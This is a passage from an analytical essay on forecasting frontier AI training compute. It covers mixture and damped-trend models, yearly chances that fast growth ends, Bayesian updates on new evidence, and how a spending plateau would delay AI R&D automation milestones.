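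Even then, the change would be hard to see at first. Suppose the total computing power of the chips bought each year has been growing 2.5x a year, and then spending stops growing. Each year's purchases would still have 1.49 times the computing power of the previous year's, and the older chips would still be running. If no chips wore out, the world's stock of AI compute would grow 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third.

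A fall in orders would appear first in companies' spending plans and chip sales, up to two years later in the opening of new sites, and last in the training record. If companies cut their orders in early 2027, Hyperion could still open on time and host a record run in 2028. The reverse could also happen. Under current plans, the largest site stays at about 1.5 million H100 equivalents until October 2027, so the single-site record could stay flat for most of that year even while orders kept growing.

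## Combining the readings into one forecast

The evidence doesn't settle whether training compute will keep growing fast, so a forecast based on only one reading could be badly wrong. A forecaster can instead give each possible path a probability and forecast the range of outcomes. The simplest way is to weight a few fixed paths. Other ways are to let the growth rate shrink every year or to assume a yearly chance that fast growth ends for good.

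### Weighting several paths

A mixture gives each path i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The chance that training compute C exceeds some level x is then:

P(C > x) = w₁P₁(C > x) + w₂P₂(C > x) + …

Suppose a forecaster assigns 60% probability to the trend reading and 40% to a level shift that is already complete. The chance that the largest training run of July 2030 exceeds 10²⁹ FLOP is then about 60%, because nearly all outcomes under the trend reading are above that level and nearly all outcomes under the level shift are below it.

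Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla used a mixture in *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning*, their 2022 report for Epoch AI. They assumed that compute would double every six months until a "reversion date", then slow towards the Moore's law rate of doubling about every 20 months. To estimate the date, they repeated Carey's affordability calculation with newer data and weighted three scenarios by judgement.

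| Time for computation to get ten times cheaper | Fast growth lasts about | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

They then simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a reversion date R for each. Growth slows gradually along each path:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1−w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

The formula gives w = 0.61 at the reversion date, not the one half given in the report. It takes about 18% longer for w to fall to one half, so if the reversion date is eight years away, that takes 9.4 years.

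The median projection for the largest training run in 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 used 3.6 times as much compute as the top of that range. The projection was probably too low mainly because its starting level was too low. Working back from the 2025 median at the fast growth rate gives 1 to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 that year. The simulation varied the growth rates and the reversion date but kept the starting level fixed, although the starting level matters most over three years.

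The median projection for 2030 was 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹. Grok 4 reached the bottom of that range in 2025. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla described all these figures as projections of past trends, not as their best guesses.

### Building a path from its inputs

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, built a single path from the supply of chips. The forecast supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected chip efficiency to improve 1.35x a year and chip production to grow 1.65x, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25x. He also expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow 1.5x a year, which gives the company 3.4x annual growth. Multiplying the company's compute by the share it uses for training gave these runs:

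| Training period | Company's share of world compute | Share used for training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Astra used about a quarter of the compute in the second row, and OpenAI released it seven months after that run was due to finish. Dean forecast the supply of chips accurately. He projected a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents for 2025, and chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of that year. His main error was in how much of a company's compute goes into one model, which he had labelled a best guess. His second run uses 40% of the company's chips for about eight months, whereas Astra used at most 14% of OpenAI's for three to four months.

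Dean also forecasts a later slowdown. Advanced AI chips took up at most 3% of the most relevant production lines at the chipmaker TSMC in 2023, so AI companies could expand for years by taking capacity from other products. After 2027, he expects the supply of silicon wafers to limit growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year, down from 1.65x. At his rate of improvement in chip efficiency, annual production of computing power would then grow about 1.7x a year.

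Epoch AI's projections of how many models will pass given compute thresholds start from spending. Epoch assumes that the computing cluster for the largest run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, then projects forward under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | Developers finish the clusters under construction, then spending levels off |
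| Median | $200 billion | Spending grows about 3x a year until 2030, then 20% a year |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | Investors expect widespread automation; spending growth slows to 30% a year after 2030 |

Epoch AI found that these paths roughly agreed with forecasts from 13 staff members, but it did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. It also tested its method on past data. Predictions of the number of large models were off by 5 on average two years ahead and by 8.5 five years ahead. That test extrapolated the compute trend directly, so it provides little evidence about the spending scenarios.

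Even the conservative scenario includes a tenfold rise in spending after the start of 2025. A forecaster who treats the three scenarios as the full range would therefore give no weight to a one-time scale-up that ended with Grok 4.

### Letting the growth rate fade

A damped trend is a single path on which growth slows every year. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping parameter, φ, to a standard method of extrapolating a straight line. Applied to the logarithm of training compute m years ahead, their forecast is:

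log C(t + m) = log C(t) + b(φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)

If φ is 1, the full trend continues, and if φ is 0, the forecast stays at today's level. In between, each year adds less than the one before, and compute approaches a fixed ceiling. A ceiling makes little sense for training compute, because cheaper chips would keep it growing on a flat budget. It is better to damp only the growth above the slow underlying rate g:

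log C(t + m) = log C(t) + gm + (b − g)(φ + φ² + … + φᵐ)

With b at 5x a year, g at 1.49x and φ at 0.85, compute grows 4.2x in the first year, then 3.6x, 3.1x, 2.8x and 2.5x. The total growth over five years is about 330-fold, which takes the largest run from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²⁹.

Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on 1,001 business, economic and population series. It cut the average error from 18.1% to 16.2%, mostly in forecasts many steps ahead, where straight lines tended to overshoot. But the gain came from monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends. In a smaller sample that included 20 yearly series, most with strong trends, the fitted model damped only about a fifth of the yearly ones and was no more accurate than a straight line. An older system that damped every series fell well short when the trend was strong.

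Training compute is a yearly series with a strong trend, so fitting φ to its past would probably give a value near 1. The case for damping has to come from outside the series, mainly the cost of continuing. Epoch AI considers it natural to expect a similar path for AI companies' revenue, with growth slowing from 3x a year to 2x, then to 50% and then to 20% or 30%. Each step cuts growth by about 40% on a log scale, though Epoch AI doesn't say when each step would happen.

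### A yearly chance that fast growth ends

The third method assumes that fast growth has a fixed probability, h, of ending for good each year. The chance that it lasts at least n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. If it lasts k years out of five, compute grows by a factor of 5ᵏ × 1.49⁵⁻ᵏ.

The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025. The yearly chances of 15% and 30% are illustrative and not fitted to data.

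| Years of fast growth | Growth in five years | Largest run in July 2030 | Probability if h = 15% | Probability if h = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125-fold | 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 44% | 17% |
| 4 | 930-fold | 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 8% | 7% |
| 3 | 280-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 83-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 11% | 15% |
| 1 | 25-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 13% | 21% |
| 0 | 7.3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 15% | 30% |

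If the trend has a 15% chance of ending each year, the median outcome is 930-fold growth, to 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Doubling that chance to 30% lowers the median by a factor of 38, to 25-fold growth, or 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The median is an unreliable summary here because it jumps from one row to the next. It is 3,125-fold if growth has a 12% chance of ending each year, and 930-fold if the chance is 13%. It also depends on the table's assumption that growth ends only at the start of a year. If growth could end at any moment, with the same yearly chances, the medians would be about 1,300-fold and 77-fold. The chance of passing a given level is more informative. The largest run has a 61% chance of exceeding 10²⁹ FLOP in the first case and a 34% chance in the second.

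The damped trend is the average of these paths. If fast growth has a 15% chance of ending each year, the probability that it is still going in year i is 0.85ⁱ, which equals the share of the extra growth that remains in the damped formula when φ is 0.85. A later paper by Gardner and McKenzie, *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, also interprets φ as a measure of how persistent a trend is. The two methods therefore agree on average log growth, but only the model with a yearly chance of ending shows how far the outcome could be from that average.

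### Choosing the yearly chance

Laplace's rule gives a starting value from the length of the trend alone, but that value depends on how long a period counts as one trial. Suppose fast growth has lasted six years, and the forecaster wants the chance that it lasts six more. Treating the six years as one trial gives 67%. Treating them as six yearly trials gives 54%, and treating them as 72 monthly trials gives about 50%.

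Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, removed this dependence on the unit. If an event hasn't happened in T years, the chance that it doesn't happen in the next t years is:

(1 + t/T)⁻¹

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fast for about 6.5 years, so the rule gives a 57% chance of five more years of fast growth, equivalent to an 11% chance each year that it ends. Counting from 2010 raises the five-year chance to 77% and lowers the yearly chance of ending to about 5%. The rule doesn't determine which start date to use.

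For S earlier events in a fixed period, the exponent becomes −(S + 1). The compute record since 2010 includes slowdowns around 2018 and 2020. Counting both gives a 45% chance of no further slowdown in five years, which implies about a 15% chance of one each year. But compute kept growing more than 4x a year after both slowdowns, so the 15% is the chance of another slowdown like those, not of a drop to 1.49x.

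Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs poorly when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. The rule also implies that the yearly chance of the trend ending falls as the trend ages, from 13% in the first year to 9% in the fifth, counting from 2020. Rising costs suggest that this chance should instead increase, because each further year of growth is harder to pay for.

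The histories of large science budgets give a somewhat higher yearly chance that growth will end. In the six public programmes whose spending rose rapidly, the growth lasted a combined 40 years and stopped in every case. That is one ending for every 6.7 years of growth, or 15% a year. Excluding the Human Genome Project raises the rate to 20%. These rates may be too high for AI because famous projects tend to have dramatic endings, and because AI companies earn revenue that can pay for the next model.

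Construction data mostly affect which years should have a higher chance of fast growth ending permanently. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a permanent end is less likely before 2029 than after. A forecaster could put the chance of it at 5% in each of the next two years and 21% in each of the following three. The chance of five fast years is still 44%, but the chance of at most one fast year falls from 28% to 10%.

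*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects OpenAI's compute from the company's internal spending forecasts, as reported in the press. The projected growth also stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Epoch AI estimates that within a few years the leading developers could run out of other companies' compute to take over, which is another reason a slowdown is more likely later.

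Together, these sources support roughly a 5% to 10% chance each year that fast growth ends until 2028, and a 15% to 25% chance each year afterwards. These ranges are a judgement, and they depend on what "fast growth" means. If it means 3.6x a year, the rate at which the largest single run grew between GPT-3 and Astra, a constant 15% annual chance of ending gives median growth of 250-fold instead of 930-fold.

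### Common errors

Averaging the two growth rates gives a poor forecast unless the forecaster actually expects growth to slow to about 3x a year. The average of 5x and 1.49x is about 3.2x, which gives 360-fold growth over five years. If the outcome will be either 3,125-fold or 7.3-fold, that forecast is either too low by a factor of about nine or too high by a factor of about 49. The yearly-ending model allows outcomes in between, but even there the average is rarely close. With a 15% chance of ending each year, the average on a log scale is 330-fold, and the outcome falls within a factor of two of that only 9% of the time.

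Another mistake is to count one constraint twice. Epoch AI expects a limit on training time, which would slow growth from 5x to about 3.6x a year. A forecaster can model this by lowering the fast rate or by making an early end more likely, but shouldn't do both. Lowering the rate to 3.6x gives the median of 250-fold above. Also raising the yearly chance of an end from 15% to 30% for the same reason cuts the median to 18-fold.

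Published scenarios can hide the same problem. Epoch AI first set its median cluster for 2030 at about $300 billion, then reduced the figure to $200 billion because training all the models it projected would need too much electricity. Anyone who starts from $200 billion and subtracts more for power shortages counts the shortage twice.

Epoch AI's aggressive scenario is also a physical maximum rather than a prediction. Epoch reduced it from $2 trillion to $1 trillion so that total power demand, at about 700 gigawatts, would just fit within the highest outside estimate for 2030, and it calls that outcome plausible but unlikely.

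Estimates of the largest feasible training run are still useful for checking a forecast, and by this check the worked example looks too high. With a 15% chance of fast growth ending, its median is 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than twice the largest run that Epoch AI's 2024 study found probably feasible by 2030. Moving all the probability above the study's limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP down to the limit would make the limit itself the median forecast. It would be better to lower the fast growth rate to about 3.5x a year, starting from Astra, so that compute reaches the limit at the end of 2030 only if fast growth lasts until then.

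### When to change the weights

New evidence changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if growth has ended ÷ probability if it continues)

Suppose a forecaster gave a 15% chance that fast growth ended with Grok 4. Astra's estimated compute is 1.3 to 4 times as probable on the plateau path as on the trend, depending on how widely models scatter around each path. That raises the forecaster's estimate to between 19% and 41%.

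The table gives similar factors for possible future evidence. The first two rows come from the same calculation, starting from 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026 and using fivefold and twofold scatter. The other rows are rough judgements.

| Observation | Favours | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| A run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2027 | Continued growth | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| Record still at 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2027 | An end to fast growth | 1.6 to 13 |
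| Largest technology companies' 2027 investment no higher than the $920 billion annual pace of late 2026 | An end to fast growth | 3 |
| The same investment at least 50% above that pace | Continued growth | 2 |
| Computing power of chips sold grows less than 1.5x over a year | An end to fast growth | 5 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending both grow less than 1.5x over a year | An end to fast growth | 4 |
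| A training pause of a few weeks | Neither | 1 |

For the second row, the low end of the range is safer, because the largest data centre isn't due to grow much until October 2027.

The current readings are well above the warning levels. The two companies' compute spending in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* is growing 3x to 4x a year, and chip sales are growing 2.5x a year. Software gains can make capacity appear to grow faster than this. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x over the past year, while computing power grew 2.6x.

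The rows overlap. Lower budgets lead to lower chip sales, so multiplying the odds by 3 for the budgets and then by 5 for the sales would count much of the same evidence twice.

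## Carrying the compute forecast through to AI timelines

Slower growth in training compute would delay advanced AI by anywhere from zero to several decades. The delay depends on how much more compute advanced AI needs, and on whether better algorithms and research done by AI can make up for the missing compute. Forecasters disagree about both, so the same compute forecast can lead them to dates more than ten years apart.

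### What the 2018 finding implied

OpenAI presented its finding as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". Greg Brockman also used it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, might be near. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* (2019) that the same numbers could just as easily support the opposite conclusion.

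On a log scale, compute had grown 6.5 times as much since 2012 as it would have under Moore's law. The observed progress in AI was the same either way, so each tenfold increase in compute had brought only 1/6.5 as much progress as someone assuming Moore's law would have inferred. If compute growth slowed to the pace of Moore's law and nothing else changed, progress would fall to about 15% of its earlier rate.

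Garfinkel thought this pessimistic interpretation should be the default. In other sciences, such as drug development, researchers usually worry when spending rises quickly and output doesn't.

Both arguments assume that compute drives much of the progress in AI. OpenAI's also requires compute growth to continue and further increases to stay useful, while Garfinkel's requires the growth to end before AI reaches the capabilities in question. In a footnote, Garfinkel discussed the main exception, where a known amount of compute, such as an estimate based on the human brain, is nearly enough for AGI. If developers could reach that amount before growth ended, faster growth would bring AGI closer, perhaps from ten years away to five. He thought it would be very difficult to make a convincing case for every step of this argument.

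Events since then have favoured OpenAI's interpretation. Compute growth slowed from tenfold to about fivefold a year, but AI kept improving quickly. Garfinkel's claim about what happens when the surge ends is still untested, because the surge hasn't ended.

### A model that ties progress to compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker put a similar claim into mathematical form in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate. METR found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

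Their first equation makes the time horizon Y depend on training compute C and an algorithm multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C)

If better algorithms double A, a developer gets the same result as from doubling the compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A's growth rate is λ/β times E's.

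Whitfill, Snodin and Becker then assume that training and experimental compute both keep pace with the developer's total research and development (R&D) compute. Together, these steps give:

growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

Here ε is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They take λ/β to be about 0.95 from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. With these values, the log of the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as the log of compute. This fits OpenAI's record, where the two have grown at nearly the same rate.

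If growth in R&D compute halves, growth in the time horizon halves too. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3x a year. If R&D compute had been growing 3.3x a year and its growth then slowed to 1.49x a year because only chip prices were still improving, the horizon would grow a third as fast and double every 21 months.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

The argument holds only if ε stays constant, which would make a log-log plot of time horizon against training compute a straight line. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The researchers measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

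The researchers fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The lines flattened slightly for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text and the biggest had too little data for their size. When they replaced actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same predicted accuracy, R² rose to 0.949.

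This supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though with only two families. It doesn't test the second equation, which makes algorithmic progress slow down when compute growth does. The paper estimates that algorithmic progress currently multiplies effective compute by 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval equivalent to 1.9x to 37x. If algorithms kept improving 3.5x a year regardless of compute, a slowdown in compute growth from 3.3x to 1.49x a year would leave the time horizon growing two-thirds as fast as before, instead of one-third.

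### Delays under OpenAI's spending forecast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied the model to OpenAI's internal spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches each task length later, so more of the improvement has to happen after compute growth slows. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability is only about two years.

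The researchers also tried a curve in which extra training compute gradually becomes less useful. It fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though a curve with an extra parameter usually does. With this curve, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. They consider their main results a lower bound if returns diminish this way.

OpenAI's forecast dates from September 2025, and the company has probably raised its plans since. A later slowdown would shorten all these delays.

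### Faster progress since 2024

Since 2024, the time horizon has doubled about every four months, or grown 8x a year, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Under the Whitfill model, OpenAI's R&D compute would have to grow about as fast to produce this trend. But its total compute only quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, and a smaller share of it went to research in 2025. Something besides compute growth must have sped up progress, unless the faster trend is partly noise.

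Kokotajlo thinks the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which developers began to scale up rapidly in 2024. They had been using so little compute for it that they could multiply it many times without adding much to the total, but this growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of training compute. He therefore expected progress to fall back towards its long-run average. If he is right, a forecaster who extends the four-month doubling time is mistaking a one-time gain for a lasting trend.

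It is also hard to tell how quickly the best models of 2026 are improving. The longest tasks in METR's set take people about 16 hours, so the set contains too few hard tasks to measure those models reliably.

AI that helps with its own development could also speed up progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave this out of their main model, which treats compute as the only input to algorithmic research. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra compute.

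An appendix adds human researchers as a second input. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The same equation can show how much help from AI would matter if growth in R&D compute slowed from 3.3x to 1.49x a year.

| Growth in effective research labour | Horizon growth, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 1.6x a year (current staff growth) | 44% |
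| 4x a year | 76% |
| 8x a year | About 100% |

Research labour would therefore have to grow about 8x a year to cancel the slowdown completely. Kokotajlo's estimates for coding alone imply that AI could roughly triple programmers' output over the next year. If AI sped up all research as much as coding, research labour would grow about 5x, including 1.6x staff growth. But choosing experiments and interpreting the results may speed up less, and the equation assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily.

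### Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs

Cotra's 2020 model shows how much spending can matter over a longer period. To forecast when transformative AI would become affordable, she first estimated how much compute it would take to train with 2020 methods. Her estimates covered a wide range and were based partly on comparisons with the brain.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reran the model with the superforecasters' answers on spending, chip prices and algorithms. They kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required, so all the differences in the results come from those three inputs.

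| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The median date moves 40 years later, or 50 years if the comparison is with Cotra's 2022 update, which brought her median forward to 2040. The growth rate of spending accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Between 2025 and 2050, spending would grow about 1,000-fold with Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, unless it reached her ceiling on spending first, but only eightfold with the superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years.

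AI timelines also depend on chip prices. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, which would make it about 1,000 times cheaper after 25 years. The superforecasters expected it to halve every 4.1 years, which would make it about 70 times cheaper over the same period. They expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5. But their answers on algorithms were about image recognition, where progress may be easier than in AI generally.

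The 2090 date is no longer a reasonable forecast, because Grok 4 has already cost more than the superforecasters' answers implied for 2050. It also did not represent the superforecasters' own view. They put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. They probably disagreed with the model itself, and they also defined transformative AI more strictly, requiring the world economy to grow more than 15% in a year.

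Hadshar also warns that the spending inputs matter little if transformative AI needs much less compute than Cotra thought. Compute would then reach the required amount soon, even on the superforecasters' slow path.

### How the AI Futures Project treats slowing compute

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* combines compute with AI's contribution to research. It splits a developer's compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. Experiment compute and coding labour determine how many experiments the developer can complete, and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much it learns from them. The results improve software efficiency. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, the model's main measure of capability.

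In the model, slower compute growth directly reduces the growth of training runs and also slows software progress by leaving less compute for experiments. AI labour can offset part of the slowdown in software progress. But labour and experimental compute are slight complements in the model, so extra coders help less and less when the developer lacks the compute to test their work.

The group mainly forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", which it now defines as AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. It earlier forecast a similar milestone, the superhuman coder. Between April and December 2025, the typical date for that milestone in Lifland's version of the model moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

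| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including experimental compute as an input to research | 1 year |
| Other estimates, mainly about time horizons | 1 year |

Compute accounts for about two of the five years, though some of this is due to staff growth. The largest single change concerned how much AI speeds up its own development.

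By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two new ways of estimating how capable an Automated Coder would have to be, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier.

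A simplified version of the programming estimate leaves out compute. Kokotajlo thinks that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1x doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. All three numbers are uncertain. Employees at Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up in a survey, while METR measured between 1.04x and 1.2x in a study it considered biased downwards.

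That calculation assumes that compute will grow fast enough to keep the trend going until 2028. The assumption is reasonable because developers have already ordered or started building most of the capacity for those years. A spending plateau starting in 2030 would come too late to affect this forecast.

The full model lets compute trends change the growth of effective compute. But its compute projections date from December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, now expects more investment than they include. The forecasts also apply only if AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude government-imposed slowdowns.

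METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. It projects that AI will have automated more than 99% of AI R&D by 2035 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. The result is most sensitive to how quickly returns to software research diminish and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute rises. But because the forecast covers nearly a decade, it depends more than Kokotajlo's on continued compute growth.

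### Ord's expected slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow even before spending plateaus, because the cheap ways of using more compute are running out. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he predicted perhaps a slight slowdown that year and an "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute, and then roughly tenfold again. After that, further increases would raise the cost of the whole training run.

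Ord also argues that the returns to compute have always been poor. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If compute grows 5x a year, a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years, and at 1.49x a year it takes about 35 years.

How bad this is depends on how progress is measured. By Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate of ε, the same millionfold increase would make the time horizon about 500 times longer without any improvement in algorithms. A slightly lower error rate can make a long task much more achievable, because one mistake may ruin it. Ord objects that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks whose answers developers can check automatically, and that benchmarks contain many such tasks. Long horizons on software tasks may therefore overstate progress elsewhere.

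Readers raised several objections. One reader cited OpenAI's argument that better models earn more revenue, which can then pay for the next increase in compute. That revenue could justify very inefficient scaling for as long as customers keep paying more.

Another reader observed that developers have twice found new ways to use compute when an older one became too expensive, first with reinforcement learning and then by letting models compute for longer before answering. A long trend can consist of many short ones that each level off. The reader also calculated that on a flat budget, effective compute would still grow 4.2x a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, with algorithms improving 3x a year and chips 1.4x. But if algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume, algorithms wouldn't keep improving 3x a year on that budget.

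A member of the AI Futures Project responded to Ord's related claim that recent gains came largely from using more computation on each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes however much computation it uses, while GPT-5 can handle tasks of more than two hours. No practical amount of computation would bring GPT-4o up to GPT-5's level, so better training must account for much of the gain.

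As of December 2026, these arguments are unresolved because Ord's main prediction is about 2027 and later. Kokotajlo had also thought a slowdown would probably come within a year or two, but he moved in the other direction in his April update.

### Why a plateau affects distant milestones most

Suppose that progress slows to a fraction f of its former rate at date P, and that a milestone would have arrived at a later date M without the slowdown. The delay is:

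delay = (M − P) × (1/f − 1)

A slowdown in progress does not delay milestones that were expected before it starts. If progress slows to a third of its former rate, a milestone expected one year after the slowdown starts comes two years late, and one expected ten years after comes 20 years late.

The table applies this to effective compute, starting from Astra in September 2026. Training compute grows 3.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year until the end of 2030, when spending levels off and growth in training compute slows to 1.49x a year. After that, algorithms keep improving 3x a year in the third column, while in the fourth their progress slows by the same proportion as compute growth.

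| Effective compute needed, compared with Astra | No plateau | Plateau, algorithms unaffected | Plateau, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 10,000 times | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 1 million times | 2032 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 100 million times | 2034 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 10 billion times | 2036 | 2039 | 2048 |
| 1 trillion times | 2038 | 2042 | 2054 |

The plateau makes no difference to a forecaster who thinks advanced AI needs at most 10,000 times Astra's effective compute. If the forecaster thinks it needs a trillion times as much, the plateau adds 4 years if algorithmic progress is unaffected and 16 years if that slows too. The table leaves out any speed-up from AI's own research, which would bring all the later dates forward.

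The AI Futures Project's model behaves similarly. When a user changed one of its settings so that the Automated Coder arrived later, the time from that milestone to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the modellers attributed this mainly to compute growing more slowly by then.

Nobody knows how much compute advanced AI needs, so forecasters usually spread their probability over many orders of magnitude. The chance that advanced AI arrives in a given year then depends on how many orders of magnitude effective compute gains that year. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly on a log scale over the twelve orders of magnitude between Astra's level and a trillion times as much. Until the end of 2030, effective compute gains about one order of magnitude a year, so the chance of arrival is 8.5% a year. Once the plateau begins, the chance falls to 5.4% a year if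 algorithmic progress is unaffected and 2.7% if it slows too.

The chance that AI arrives by the end of 2030 is 37% on all three paths, but a plateau shifts much of the remaining probability to later years. Under these assumptions, AI is certain to arrive by the end of 2039 if there is no plateau. If spending levels off and algorithmic progress slows too, the chance by then is 61%, and the other 39% extends into the 2050s.

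Published forecasts have a similar shape, though compute isn't the only reason. In December 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. He therefore spread 40% over the five years from mid-2027 and another 40% over the more than 50 years after that. In August 2026 Halstead gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which puts 20% on those five years, compared with 60% on the roughly three and a half years before them.

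The tail could be longer still if other sources of progress end around the same time as spending growth. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov expects developers to run out of natural text around then. He also sees signs that training for reasoning mostly brings out abilities that models already have. If so, and if models trained around 2030 fall short of the crucial capabilities, he thinks the next major advance could take decades.

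A forecaster doesn't know when spending will level off, so the yearly chance of arrival should decline gradually instead of dropping at the end of 2030. It should also change as evidence comes in. If 2031 begins without advanced AI in the example above, that rules out the lower compute requirements and makes the rest more likely. The chance of arrival in the following year is then 13% if growth continues, but only 4% if spending has levelled off and algorithmic progress has slowed with it.
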